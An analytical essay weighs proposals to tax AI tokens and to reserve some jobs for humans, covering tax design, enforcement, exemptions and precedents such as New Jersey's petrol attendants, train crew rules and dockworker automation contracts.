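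### What Cuban and Amodei proposed

In May 2026 the investor Mark Cuban proposed a fixed federal tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens on commercial AI providers, according to Digital Today. He would exempt open-source models and AI that runs on personal devices, to avoid holding back innovation. He estimated that the tax would initially raise around $10 billion a year, according to Shark Tank Blog's *Mark Cuban Wants to Tax Every AI Token*. The tax would have to cover at least 20 quadrillion tokens a year to raise that much, which is about 0.2 percent of federal revenue in fiscal 2025.

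Congress could cut the charge as prices fell, but it would have to do so often. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, notes that revenue could then collapse.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested a "token tax" to Axios in May 2025, as the blog post *UBI* (2025) noted the same day. Each time a company made money from a language model, the government would receive 3 percent of the revenue and redistribute it, so nobody would have to count tokens. The Decoder quotes him as saying that this is obviously "not in my economic interest". Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* reports that he would now consider a broader base, either taxing "relevant companies" or raising capital gains tax, to pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers.

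Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has said his company would pay a 10 percent tax on its token use.

Employers pay a 7.65 percent payroll tax on wages, so with a token tax at the same rate, an employer would owe as much on a $40,000 AI bill as on a $40,000 wage. Amodei's rate is less than half of that, and Weinberg's is higher.

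### The House bill

On 6 August 2026, almost three weeks before Gates's essay, the Democratic representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) in the House. Its official purpose is "to impose a tax on artificial intelligence token usage" and to set up a Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor.

According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by a legislation-tracking service, a company that develops, modifies or sells access to a large AI model would pay the higher of two amounts each year. One is 2 percent of the market value of the tokens it processes. The other is 3 percent of what it receives for AI services, including some dealings with related companies. Casar told The New York Times, in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, that using two measures stops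 companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token.

At these rates, the tax would mainly be a tax on revenue. A company that sells $100 worth of tokens at the market price would owe the larger of $2 on their value or $3 on its revenue, so it would pay $3. It would owe more under the token measure only if the tokens were worth more than one and a half times its revenue.

That can happen when a company gives AI away or bundles it with something else. Suppose a software subscription costs $30 a month and the seller attributes only $2 of that to AI, although the customer uses tokens worth $15. The tax would be 6 cents under the revenue measure and 30 cents under the token measure. The token measure therefore makes it harder to hide AI revenue inside other products.

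The combination also partly answers a question from Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a think tank. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), he asks how anyone would identify a single token. Most companies' tax bills would not depend on identifying individual tokens, but officials would still have to estimate a market price for tokens that nobody had paid for separately.

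Both tax rates would rise with unemployment. The bill uses U-4, which counts the unemployed plus people who have given up looking for work because they believe there are no jobs for them. The lowest tax rates would apply when U-4 is 5 percent or less. In November 2026 it was about 4.2 percent, judging by the official figures for unemployment and discouraged workers. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had also tied its policy proposals to unemployment, suggesting government responses for unemployment rates of 5 percent, 10 percent and an unspecified "unprecedented" level.

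Unemployment is an imperfect trigger. It rises in any recession, so AI companies could face a higher tax because of a banking crisis. It can also miss jobs lost to AI, because U-4 leaves out people who stop looking for work for reasons other than discouragement. If AI pushed older clerks into early retirement, for example, the tax rate might not change.

All the revenue would go into a trust fund, mainly to create jobs in 17 areas such as child care, housing and local news. States, cities, tribes, schools and non-profits would compete for grants to hire people for at least 30 hours a week, with health insurance and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. If each job cost $60,000 a year, a 3 percent tax on $100 billion of AI revenue would pay for 50,000 of them. Casar prefers this to a small universal basic income, which he calls "dystopic", because he thinks Americans want to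 work.

The bill is far from becoming law. The House referred it to two committees, and PRIA lists one other sponsor, the Democrat Ro Khanna, and no votes. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. In *Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert*, Rohit Kumar of the accounting firm PwC told Leddy that he was hearing nothing about AI taxes from Republicans.

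### How much could a small tax raise?

Suppose 10 million workers permanently lost their jobs and employers spent $20,000 a year on AI to replace each one. AI companies would take in another $200 billion a year, and a 3 percent tax on that would raise $6 billion. By the earlier estimate, those job losses would cost the government about $150 billion a year, so covering them would take a 75 percent tax on the same sales. Taxing existing AI sales as well would raise more, but a tax of a few percent could not replace the revenue governments now get from taxing wages and salaries.

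Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporation tax because they are not profitable. A tax on their revenue would bring in money now. Casar argues that it would also raise more as companies used more AI, whereas corporate profits might have nothing to do with AI.

AI companies would probably pass much of the tax on to customers, especially if they were already losing money. That would serve Gates's aim of making it more expensive to replace workers, but it would fit less well with Casar's promise to make big AI companies "pay their fair share".

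### Checking the numbers

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, make the most detailed case for token taxes. The three Oxford researchers propose that AI companies pay a percentage of the price of tokens they sell to final users. Companies with revenue below a set threshold would be exempt.

They see two main advantages. Governments could enforce the tax through the cloud companies whose computers run the models, and they could charge it where the customer is. If a customer in Kenya spent $1 million on an American model, Kenya could collect $100,000 at a 10 percent rate, even if the model ran in Virginia. Revenue from a tax on the AI company's profits or data centres would usually go to a richer country. The design therefore suits Gates's aim of sharing AI's gains with poor countries, although the United States might retaliate. It threatened tariffs when European countries taxed digital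 services.

Irwin and colleagues expect some AI companies to cheat. A company can often split the same text into tokens in several valid ways and report the lowest count. It can use a cheaper model than it claims. It can also misreport reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working out an answer, which users may never see.

They therefore propose checks in three stages. The cloud company first compares the reported tokens with its own records, without looking inside the model. If that fails, the tax authority charges for the number of tokens that similar models typically use. For example, if a company reports 300 tokens per request and similar models average 1,000, it pays tax on 1,000. As a last resort, the AI company has to show auditors how the model produced its answers.

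The researchers acknowledge that the first two methods do not yet work reliably, so for now governments would need the most intrusive one. The cloud company may also be a poor choice to do the checking, since some companies, such as Google, develop their own models and run them on their own cloud. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same rules to such a company, even though it would be checking itself.

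A percentage tax avoids much of this trouble because it depends on how much the customer paid. A company that charges $1,000 owes $100 at a 10 percent rate whether it reports 400 million tokens or 500 million. Tax authorities already know how to check invoices and bank records. Token counts matter much more for Cuban's fixed charge, and for the free or bundled tokens that the House bill would value at market prices. Casar makes a simpler argument in The American Prospect that the tax could be collected, since AI companies already track usage to bill their largest customers.

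Irwin and colleagues also compare their tax with one on floating-point operations, the basic calculations that AI chips perform. If a company found a way to write the same website code with half as many calculations, a tax on calculations would fall by half, although the AI replaced just as much human work. They say the token tax would stay the same because the number of tokens had not changed, but this is true only of a fixed charge per token. Their own tax is a percentage of the price, so it would also fall by half if the company passed on the saving by halving its price.

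### Should businesses pay?

In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) would tax AI services that people buy for themselves and exempt AI that businesses use to produce something else. A consumer chatbot subscription would be taxed, but AI used in a factory or research laboratory would not. They accept a tax on automated services sold to the public, such as robot deliveries, but oppose taxes on robots and computing power, at least while people still direct investment. They compare a compute tax to taxing steel during the Industrial Revolution. Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

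Their reasoning follows the production-efficiency argument against robot taxes. They also want to prevent tax from building up along a supply chain. Suppose a developer sells $100 worth of tokens to a start-up, which uses them in a legal tool that it sells to a law firm for $200. A 3 percent tax on both sales comes to $9. A large company that developed the model and sold the tool itself would pay only $6. Taxing every sale therefore favours large companies that both develop models and sell the tools that use them.

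Korinek and Lockwood's proposal works well if the aim is to raise money without slowing investment, but it does much less to keep people in their jobs because it exempts businesses. An insurer that replaced its claims clerks with AI would pay no token tax, while a pensioner with a $20-a-month chatbot subscription would. Irwin and colleagues adopt the same exemption, even though they also want to stop the tax system from favouring AI over workers.

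The exemption leaves some protection for human work. A tax on driverless taxi rides would make a taxi with a driver slightly more competitive, because passengers buy the ride directly. But Gates expects many of the first job losses in customer support, software and paralegal work, where the buyers of AI are usually businesses.

In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel complain that lawmakers have started choosing a tax before deciding what they want it to achieve. Gates has two aims, which call for different designs. A tax meant to slow the replacement of workers has to fall on businesses, while one meant to raise money with the least harm to growth should mostly spare them.

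### Do tokens measure lost jobs?

Etzioni compares taxing tokens to taxing keystrokes, because both measure effort rather than the displacement of workers. He argues that a class using an AI tutor for calculus consumes tokens continuously, while a model that replaces a 40-person customer centre might use relatively few.

As a rough example, suppose each of the 40 employees earned $40,000 and answered 50 calls a day, 250 days a year. An AI system replacing them might process 50,000 tokens per call, because it rereads its instructions, the customer's records and the conversation before each reply. It would use 25 billion tokens a year, costing $50,000 at $2 per million. If each of 30 students in a class used 200,000 tokens a day for 180 days, the class would use 1.08 billion tokens, costing $2,160 at the same price.

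On these assumptions, the customer centre pays far more tax than the class, so Etzioni's comparison is too harsh. But 23 such classes would together pay about as much as the centre without displacing any workers. The tax would also cover only a small fraction of the government's loss. The centre would owe $1,500 at 3 percent, or $12,500 at 50 cents per million tokens, while 40 displaced workers would cost the government about $600,000 a year.

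Recovering that $600,000 would take a tax of 1,200 percent. The company would still save money, since its total AI bill of $650,000 would be far below the $1.7 million it used to spend on staff. But at the same rate, the class would pay about $28,000 instead of $2,160, and the school would probably cancel the tutor.

This objection applies to all four designs, because revenue and computing power do not measure lost jobs either. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* adds that AI replaces workers in some cases and helps them in others. The House bill links the tax to job losses across the country by raising the rate with unemployment, but it still charges the tutor and the customer centre at the same rate.

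The House bill does tie the tax to displacement in one case, that of open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so there may be no sale to tax. A company that deploys one would pay the tax if it uses the model to cut workforce costs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). This rule targets the displacement Gates is worried about, but it would be hard to enforce. A company that stopped replacing retiring staff could blame weak sales, and a tax inspector would have to prove that AI was the reason.

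### Models that run locally or abroad

Etzioni's most serious objection is that nobody could collect the tax. AI models already run on laptops and phones, and on servers in countries that would refuse to take part. He argues that each dollar of tax would make a Chinese model look cheaper.

How many customers would leave to avoid the tax depends on its rate. A company with a $1 million AI bill would save $30,000 by avoiding a 3 percent tax, which would not pay for even one engineer to set up and maintain its own system. Avoiding a 75 percent tax would save $750,000, enough to pay for several engineers and some hardware. The tax could lose much of its revenue if only a few customers left, since Fortune reports that the top 1 percent of business spenders provide about 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. Customers are already willing to switch models, as the share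 of usage going to the most advanced ones fell from about 53 percent in early August to 45 percent by September.

A tax on sales could also cover foreign providers. Many countries already require foreign companies to pay value-added tax on the digital services they sell to local consumers. A Chinese provider that sold openly to American businesses could face the same tax as OpenAI. Collecting from a provider with no office or bank account in the United States would be harder, though the government could make the provider's American customers pay the tax instead.

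The bigger gap is models that companies run on their own computers, which Cuban deliberately leaves out. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips, with technology in the chips to verify how companies use them. The register might reveal a large data centre, but it would miss a small model on an office laptop. A tax on chip sales would reach both companies that run their own models and cloud providers in the United States. It would not reach foreign data centres, and it would also tax chips used for weather forecasting or video games.

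### ITIF's objections to a compute tax

ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* argues that a compute tax would slow productivity growth, drive investment abroad, and do little to protect the tax base. ITIF also considers the mass unemployment that the tax is meant to address very unlikely.

The productivity objection applies to any tax on AI that businesses use, but it is weaker when the rate is low. A 3 percent tax would not stop the customer centre from automating. Korinek and Lockwood's design mostly avoids the problem by exempting businesses.

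The objection about investment is much stronger against a tax on computing power than against a tax on sales. ITIF notes that AI firms are already looking at Brazil and Mexico for data centres. If an American company moved its servers to Brazil, it would escape a US tax on computing power but still owe a tax on its sales to American customers.

ITIF questions whether governments need the money, an objection that applies to every design of the tax. It calculates that when workers receive about 57 percent of national income, their share would have to fall by 5 percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined. That share has fallen by an average of about 0.1 points a year over 73 years and, on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, by about 0.4 points a year since 2000.

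ITIF is probably right that total revenue will not collapse soon. But revenue can grow and still fall short if many more people need support, and Gates is concerned about both revenue and the need for support.

On unemployment, ITIF estimates that at most 8 percent of jobs are at high risk of automation and expects economic growth to create others. Eight percent of American jobs is about 13 million, so even this estimate would mean great hardship if people took years to find new work. The House bill's sliding rate partly answers the objection, because the tax stays at 2 or 3 percent if unemployment stays low. The computer scientist Serena Booth says in Casar's announcement that the tax "will raise little revenue" if Silicon Valley is wrong about job losses.

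### How could medicine and education be exempt?

Gates wants beneficial uses such as medicine and education to continue at full speed. A government could exempt certain buyers, products or uses, or refund the tax.

Exempting certain buyers is the simplest approach. Many American states already exempt schools and charities from sales tax, and the House bill would exclude some research and non-profit uses. But a non-profit hospital could then replace its billing clerks with AI tax-free, while a private clinic would pay tax on AI that reads scans. A student using a chatbot at home would also pay the tax.

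Exempting products from the tax would work for specialised tools. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already reviews medical software, so the tax authority could exempt a stroke-detection system that the FDA had cleared. General-purpose chatbots would be harder to exempt, because people can use the same subscription to get help with homework and to write advertisements. AI companies would have to sell separate versions for education and stop other customers from using them.

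Exempting certain uses would match Gates's aim most closely, but someone would have to classify every request. AI companies could do this automatically, though they would have to examine what patients and students type. The companies would also have a reason to classify too many requests as exempt, since a lower tax would make their product cheaper.

Korinek and Lockwood's design would exempt a drug company's use of AI in research, and probably a private hospital's use of it to read scans, because both are business uses. It would tax a patient who paid for a chatbot to explain test results and a family that paid for an AI tutor. It would therefore exempt much of medicine but less of education.

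A refund may be the most practical way to exempt schools and hospitals. They would pay the tax, then send in their invoices to get the money back. Officials would have to decide which institutions qualified, but they would not have to inspect anyone's conversations with AI. A hospital could still get a refund on AI that replaced its clerks, unless it had to account for medical and office tools separately.

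How much this matters depends on the tax rate. A school that spends $10,000 a year on AI would pay $300 under a 3 percent tax, which is unlikely to stop it from using a good AI tutor. If the school spent that $10,000 on a model costing 7 cents per million tokens, a fixed tax of 50 cents per million would add more than $71,000.

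## What are "Human Reserved" jobs, and which jobs would qualify?

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Gates would keep some work "Human Reserved", even when machines could do it, either because it is deeply personal or because the people who do it are unlikely to find other jobs. The first is a good reason to protect particular tasks, but few of the jobs he expects AI to take first are deeply personal. Protecting people who can't change jobs would cover more workers, though helping them directly could cost much less.

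### Where the idea came from

Gates's father died of Alzheimer's disease in 2020. In the late stages, professional carers looked after him day and night. Gates recalls that they knew when his father was hungry even when he could not tell them. Gates calls something in that care "irreplaceably human" and says that "No robot could or should have done it," according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Bill Gates' Take on Jobs and AI*.

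Whether robots could give such care is a separate question from whether they should. A rule matters only if robots are good enough to replace the carers, since families would otherwise keep hiring people anyway. In that case, Gates has to explain why a care home should not use the robots. He separates the two questions in his other example, telling a patient that she has an incurable disease. He sees no technical reason why a robot couldn't do this, but writes that "it shouldn't."

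Gates had mentioned a milder version of the idea to the television host Jimmy Fallon in 2025. Jeans (2025) reports in *Bill Gates* that he said people would reserve some things for themselves, such as playing sport for an audience, while machines took over making things, moving things and growing food. Sport needs no legal protection, because spectators already prefer to watch people. By August 2026 he was proposing a whole domain that society would "set aside" (quoted in The National, 2026).

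### Work in which the person matters

Gates told Axios that childcare and jury service also suit people better than machines (*Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI*). The reasons for wanting a person differ by job. A patient who learns that she is dying may want comfort from someone who will also die one day. Small children learn how to treat other people from the adults who look after them, which is also why Gates worries about AI companions. Jurors judge on behalf of their community, and a machine would not belong to that community no matter how accurate its verdicts were.

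None of this requires a ban if people can choose for themselves. Patients who want a human doctor can go to a clinic that employs one, if they can afford it. The case for a rule is stronger when someone else makes the choice. Toddlers and people with advanced Alzheimer's cannot choose who looks after them, and an insurer might save money by having a chatbot deliver diagnoses that patients, not the insurer, have to hear.

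Reserving only the most personal tasks would save few jobs. Jury service is not a job. If a cancer specialist spends two hours of a 40-hour week breaking bad news, reserving that task would protect 5 percent of her working time. Reserving childcare and elder care would protect far more employment, because personal contact takes up most of the workday. Customer support, software engineering and paralegal work, where Gates expects some of the first losses, would hardly qualify.

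### Workers who cannot easily change jobs

Gates gives the example of a 55-year-old who has worked in construction all his life. Gates argues that nobody can tell him to work in an elder care home and expect him to find it fulfilling. He told Axios that protection for such workers would be temporary, while other jobs would be reserved for people "forever". He also suggests introducing AI into some occupations slowly, over years or decades.

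Temporary protection works best if it covers individual workers instead of whole occupations. If a government reserved bricklaying for people for 12 years, until today's 55-year-olds reached 67, a 20-year-old could take up the trade and lose it at 32. The government could instead let building firms replace bricklayers with machines as each one retired. The robot tax that Rebelo and colleagues calculated would also end once the existing workers had retired.

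Protecting existing staff would not help young people who never get hired, and they seem to have lost the most so far. The Next Web's *Bill Gates proposes ‘Human Reserved’ jobs and a tax on AI tokens* mentions Swiss research that found fewer job advertisements for people starting their careers. If protection also covered new recruits, employers would have another reason not to hire them.

Oren Etzioni supports reserving the moments when human contact is the point, but he opposes protecting jobs just because the workers have no other jobs to go to. He writes in GeekWire that such protection saves the job only for a while and makes the service more expensive. He would rather top up the pay of people who move to lower-paid work.

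Topping up a worker's pay in a new job can cost much less than reserving the old one. In the earlier example, keeping a $40,000 worker instead of a $20,000 robot costs the employer $23,060 a year. If the worker moved to a care job at $34,900, which Etzioni gives as the median for home health and personal care aides, making up the lost pay would cost $5,100 a year. The worker might still hate the new job, as Gates points out, but the top-up would cost almost $18,000 a year less. Some 55-year-olds would probably rather have part of that money and retire early than stay on a building site.

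### A ban, or a person in charge?

Gates would allow AI in some reserved fields. He told Axios that "you wouldn't want to completely ban" it in education and health care. He expects teaching and mental health care to be a mix of human and AI work, with a person in charge who uses AI to do more. Tom's Guide's *‘Human Reserved’: Bill Gates says some jobs should be off-limits to AI* gives the example of a teacher who could use AI to find out where a student is struggling without handing over the class.

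Many companies already keep a "human in the loop", meaning someone who checks or approves what an AI system does. According to Redmond Channel Partner, companies do this because AI makes mistakes, whereas Gates wants some roles to stay human even if AI stops making them.

Requiring a person to be in charge protects the role but not the number of jobs. If AI enables a therapist to treat 40 patients instead of 20, a clinic with 200 patients needs five therapists instead of ten. To keep all ten, the government would have to limit how many patients each could treat. AI could then improve the therapy but could do little to lower its price, and cheaper therapy is one of the benefits Gates hopes for.

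The person in charge may also have little real control. A doctor who gets 30 seconds to approve each AI diagnosis will approve nearly all of them.

Reserving too much could harm patients. Redmond Channel Partner describes a hypothetical AI system that diagnoses disease more accurately than the average doctor. If doctors missed five cancers in every 100 and the system missed three, reserving diagnosis for doctors would mean two more missed cancers in every 100. Reserving only the conversation about the result would not make the diagnosis less accurate. This is a good reason to reserve narrow tasks. The Next Web similarly interprets Gates's plan for hospitals as a choice of which functions stay with people.

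### Is it like a nature reserve?

GeekWire reports that Gates compares reserved work to a nature reserve. People could build roads and houses there, but they choose not to because they would lose too much.

The comparison suits care work fairly well. A forest can take centuries to grow back, and an occupation can also be slow to recover. If hospitals stopped training nurses for a generation, few experienced nurses would be left to teach new ones. The comparison suits the construction worker less well. His protection would end when he retired, and the customer would get the same house whether he or a machine built it. His livelihood is the thing worth preserving, and a government can also do that with money.

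Reserved jobs also differ from nature reserves in who pays for them. A government that creates a nature reserve often buys the land, so taxpayers share the expense. If it reserves a job and does nothing else, the customers pay. At Gates's rates of $20 an hour for a person and $10 for a robot, a family that needed 40 hours of care a week would pay an extra $20,800 a year, and the sickest people would pay the most because they need the most care.

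Reserving jobs for people in one country doesn't stop other countries from using machines, so a protected factory can lose customers to foreign competitors. Suppose a table requires $50 worth of wood and five hours of work, and costs $150 if people make it or $100 if robots do. A country that reserved furniture-making for people would need a tariff of about 50 percent to keep out cheaper imports, and it would still struggle to sell its tables abroad.

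Gates raises the trade problem but does not solve it. It is most serious in manufacturing, yet he told Axios that factory workers near the end of their careers were an example of people to protect. Childcare, elder care and construction are easier to reserve because most of the work has to be done on site. But a building firm could obey a rule that only people may lay bricks while ordering finished walls from an automated factory.

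Countries could also reserve different jobs. Japan has a shrinking workforce and too few young carers, so Gates thinks it may welcome robots in elder care. The lawyers Forrest and Caravello discuss this flexibility in their podcast *Bill Gates on the “Turbulent AI Era”*. Caravello likes it but notes that it raises the question of trade. That question is easy to answer for care, because a robot that helps a patient in Osaka does not compete with a carer in Ohio.

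Gates also leaves open who would decide which jobs to reserve, what criteria they would use, and how they would stop companies from using robots anyway. He proposes his tax separately, although The Next Web describes it as the mechanism for reserving jobs. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes Human Reserved as a prohibition. A tax would be an unreliable way to reserve a job because it would have to rise every time robots got cheaper.

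### Could people keep 40 percent of jobs?

Gates has tried to estimate how many jobs a society could save this way. "In a very extreme form of it," he told Axios, people could initially keep 40 percent of jobs, "But that's as high as I can get." He found even that figure harder to reach than he had expected. The Next Web therefore overstates his view when it describes 40 percent as the share that society could "realistically" reserve.

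GeekWire describes the figure differently, reporting that Gates talked to Claude about ways to raise the share of *work* reserved for people to 40 percent, with shorter workdays and earlier retirement to spread that work around. Neither outlet explains how he arrived at the number.

The difference between jobs and work affects how many people stay employed. For example, 100 people who each work 40 hours a week work 4,000 hours in total. If machines do everything except a reserved 40 percent, 1,600 hours are left. Those hours could employ 40 people full time, leaving 60 out of work, or 80 people for 20 hours each, in which case the other 20 would have to retire. If the workers' ages were spread evenly between 20 and 65, those 20 would be everyone over 56.

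Shorter hours share out the work but do not replace the lost pay. If 120 people earning $20 an hour go from 40 hours a week to 20, each earns $400 a week instead of $800, and the group loses $48,000 a week. Robots that do the other 2,400 hours at $10 an hour cost $24,000, so automation saves $24,000, half of what the workers lose. Unless machines became cheaper or produced much more, a government could not restore everyone's income even if it took the entire saving.

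Many people would also have to change jobs. If the reserved work were mostly care and teaching, splitting 40 full-time jobs into 80 half-time ones would require 40 people from other occupations to learn the work. Gates's 55-year-old builder could soon retire early instead, but a 45-year-old clerk would have to retrain.

Gates's word "initially" matters too. He plans to protect some jobs only temporarily, so the reserved share would probably shrink as those workers retired.

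### Who would do the caring?

Etzioni calls the Human Reserved category Gates's "best idea but his most privileged one". He argues in GeekWire that reserving care work for people assumes people are available to do it. Home health and personal care aides are poorly paid, and he cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics projection of roughly 765,000 openings a year in that occupation through 2034. A third of home care aides are immigrants, and he expects tighter immigration enforcement to threaten the supply. If carers are scarce and robots are forbidden, families will bid against each other and the poorest will have no one to care for them.

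The number of openings is limited evidence of a shortage because the Bureau's projections include openings created when workers leave an occupation. A job with low pay and high turnover therefore has many openings even if employers fill them all.

Etzioni's point about money is stronger. Round-the-clock care takes 168 hours a week, or just over four full-time aides, who together would earn about $147,000 a year at the median pay he gives. Gates himself told Scientific American Custom Media that his family was fortunate to have the resources for excellent care during the 13 years his father lived with the disease, and that most families do not have that option.

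Etzioni would pay for enough aides to cover the hours that need a person and use machines for the rest. He describes Jan Worrell, an 85-year-old who lives alone in Washington State with ElliQ, an AI companion. It interacts with her about eight times a day and encourages her to drink fluids and keep moving. Etzioni sits on ElliQ's board, but he is right that taking ElliQ away would not bring Worrell a human visitor.

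Gates could reply that Etzioni is describing today's labour market, whereas Human Reserved is meant for a time when machines have displaced millions of people. Care work might then attract plenty of applicants. But that would hold down wages, and Gates doubts that an older builder would be happy in the job. Money from Gates's tax could make care work more attractive. Paying a million aides $10,000 a year more would cost $10 billion, as much as Mark Cuban expects his token tax to raise at first.

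Gates could also say that he does not want a complete ban on AI in health care, so Worrell could keep ElliQ. Gates and Etzioni would then disagree mainly about which hours need a person.

He might add that doing nothing would also favour the rich. If robots became cheap, public programmes might offer poor patients only robots while wealthy families kept hiring people. That is a serious risk, but banning robots would not by itself provide patients with human carers. A publicly funded right to some hours of human care would provide them, and families could still use machines for the rest of the week. Twenty hours a week would cost about $17,450 a year per patient in wages.

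### Would a protected job still be worth having?

Redmond Channel Partner suggests, and Gates agrees, that some occupations may be worth preserving because work gives people something that a government payment cannot. The overdose deaths that followed car-plant closures partly support this view, but they do not show that a job that exists only because the law protects it would prevent such harm.

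Whether a reserved job makes people feel needed may depend on the job. A carer can see that her patient is better off because she is there. A clerk who knows that software could do his work for half the price may find it harder to feel needed, though he still has colleagues, a routine and a wage.

It may also be too early to decide which jobs need protection. The Next Web reports that the chief executive of Adecco, a recruitment company, argues that AI is changing jobs rather than destroying them. Some employers have quietly rehired people they had replaced, generally on worse terms. If many employers find that they automated too soon, permanent bans would be unnecessary in most occupations. A temporary rule could still have helped the rehired workers, who might have kept their original pay while their employers learned what the machines could not do.

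## Have societies reserved work for people before, and what happened?

Legislatures, regulators and unions have reserved work for people, and some of their rules have lasted decades. The rules have worked best for services that customers have to buy locally. They help much less with the office and factory jobs that Gates also worries about.

These precedents help with the four questions Gates leaves open: who decides, by what criteria, how to stop companies from cheating, and what happens to trade.

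### Petrol pumps in New Jersey

New Jersey is the only US state that bans drivers from filling their own tanks. According to the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants* (2026), a small station in the 1940s offered self-service at lower prices. Larger stations petitioned for a ban, citing safety and jobs, and got one in 1949. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the episode a price-fixing scheme.

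Pumps were riskier to use in the 1940s, so the safety argument for the ban may have been sound at first. Drivers in every other state now fill their own tanks, and supporters of the ban mostly defend it as a source of jobs and convenience. The Knee Center estimates that it supports about 7,000 attendant jobs at around $16 an hour. Monmouth University's *The Pumping Predicament* puts the number at 7,410 by assuming two attendants at each of 3,205 stations, but that multiplication gives 6,410.

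The best evidence on prices comes from Oregon, which introduced a similar ban in 1951. Oregon allowed self-service in rural counties in 2018, and in a research brief for the Cato Institute, the economist Vitor Melo compared prices there with prices in counties that kept the ban. He found that petrol became 4.4 cents a gallon cheaper where the ban ended. A driver who uses 656 gallons a year, the US average, would save about $29. Melo expects a bigger saving in New Jersey because wages are higher there. Monmouth expects no more than a few cents a gallon, because attendants prevent accidents and so reduce stations' insurance costs.

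If six million New Jersey drivers each paid an extra $29 a year, the total would be $174 million, or about $25,000 for each of 7,000 jobs. A full-time attendant earns about $32,000, so drivers pay most of the attendants' wages. But each driver pays so little that few have a reason to campaign against the ban.

Many people also like the service. News 12 New Jersey cites a poll in which 73 percent of residents did not want to pump their own petrol. Governor Phil Murphy said in 2019 that trying to end the ban would be "political suicide", according to The Conversation. Oregon did end its ban in 2023, after 72 years.

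### Train crews

The average US train crew shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, even though 22 states had minimum-crew laws early in the twentieth century. In 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* made two people the minimum for most trains. The agency had taken up the issue after an oil train with a one-person crew derailed and exploded in Quebec in 2013, killing 47 people.

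A railway can still switch to one-person crews if it proves that they are at least as safe. Large railways, and any railway that wants to start carrying hazardous materials this way, must submit a risk assessment. The public then has 60 days to comment, and the agency normally decides within 120 days of receiving the application. Small railways that carry other freight only have to notify the agency and adopt certain safety rules. First Coast Railroad has applied to run trains with one person, according to PRIA's *One-Person Train Crews* (2026).

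The evidence that a second person prevents accidents is thin. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit upheld the regulation in August in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), which describes the agency's evidence. The agency cited a rise of more than 40 percent in the rate of accidents caused by human error from 2013 to 2022. But most trains had at least two people on board, so the increase does not show that one-person crews are more dangerous. The agency also cited research on how crews work together and first-hand accounts of close calls, including one in which a conductor ran out onto the front of the engine to warn a child on the track.

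The Association of American Railroads, which represents the large railways, quotes federal accident investigators who said in 2015 that there was too little data to show that a second person prevents accidents. The judges upheld the rule by two to one, reasoning that the agency does not have to wait for a rare catastrophe before acting. They required the rule to be reasonable, which is a lower standard than proof that it saves lives.

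The agency estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years. If a second crew member costs $100,000 a year, that would pay for fewer than seven people over the decade, so the agency cannot have expected the rule to preserve many jobs. The railways argued that the largest cost would be the wages they could otherwise have saved by using smaller crews. The judges called this speculation, since railways can still apply to use smaller crews.

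### Therapy in Illinois

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy to the public. They may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, and for drafting treatment plans that they review and approve. AI may not conduct therapy with clients or detect their emotions. Gates expects a similar arrangement in mental health care.

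Illinois's professional licensing department says the state's ban on AI therapy protects patients from unqualified products and also protects the jobs of thousands of therapists (IDFPR, *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois*, 2025).

Unlike the train rule, the law makes no exception for a machine that proves as good as a person. If a chatbot helped 60 patients in 100 and the average therapist helped 50, selling the chatbot as therapy would still be illegal. The law exempts self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy, and a chatbot company could argue that its product qualifies. It is too early to tell whether the law has made patients safer or increased therapists' employment.

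### A union contract on the docks

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts have limited automation through bargaining instead of legislation. The *Master Contract* between their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, and the United States Maritime Alliance, which represents port employers, bans fully automated terminals until September 2030. It also bans remote control of the cranes that load and unload ships. Cranes that stack containers in the yard may run by remote control, but each needs at least one operator when the terminal is serving ships and lorries at the same time.

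An employer that wants to introduce a new machine must negotiate with the local union for up to 120 days. If they don't agree, the dispute goes to a joint committee and then to an arbitrator. The union can therefore delay a machine for six months or more, but it cannot always block one.

The contract slows job losses but doesn't stop them. Employers agreed to add one job for each new semi-automated crane, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, but such a crane still needs less labour than an ordinary one. The Port of Virginia has 116 semi-automated cranes and plans to add 36 more, which would mean 36 extra jobs.

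Estimates of the wider effects come from interested parties. The union has blamed automation for the loss of about 600 jobs in Los Angeles and Long Beach, where its contract does not apply (S&P Global, 2023). Port operators say American ports are falling behind more automated ones such as Rotterdam and Singapore (Fortune, 2025). The contract raises the top basic wage from $39 to $63 an hour, which will give employers more reason to automate if the limits ever end.

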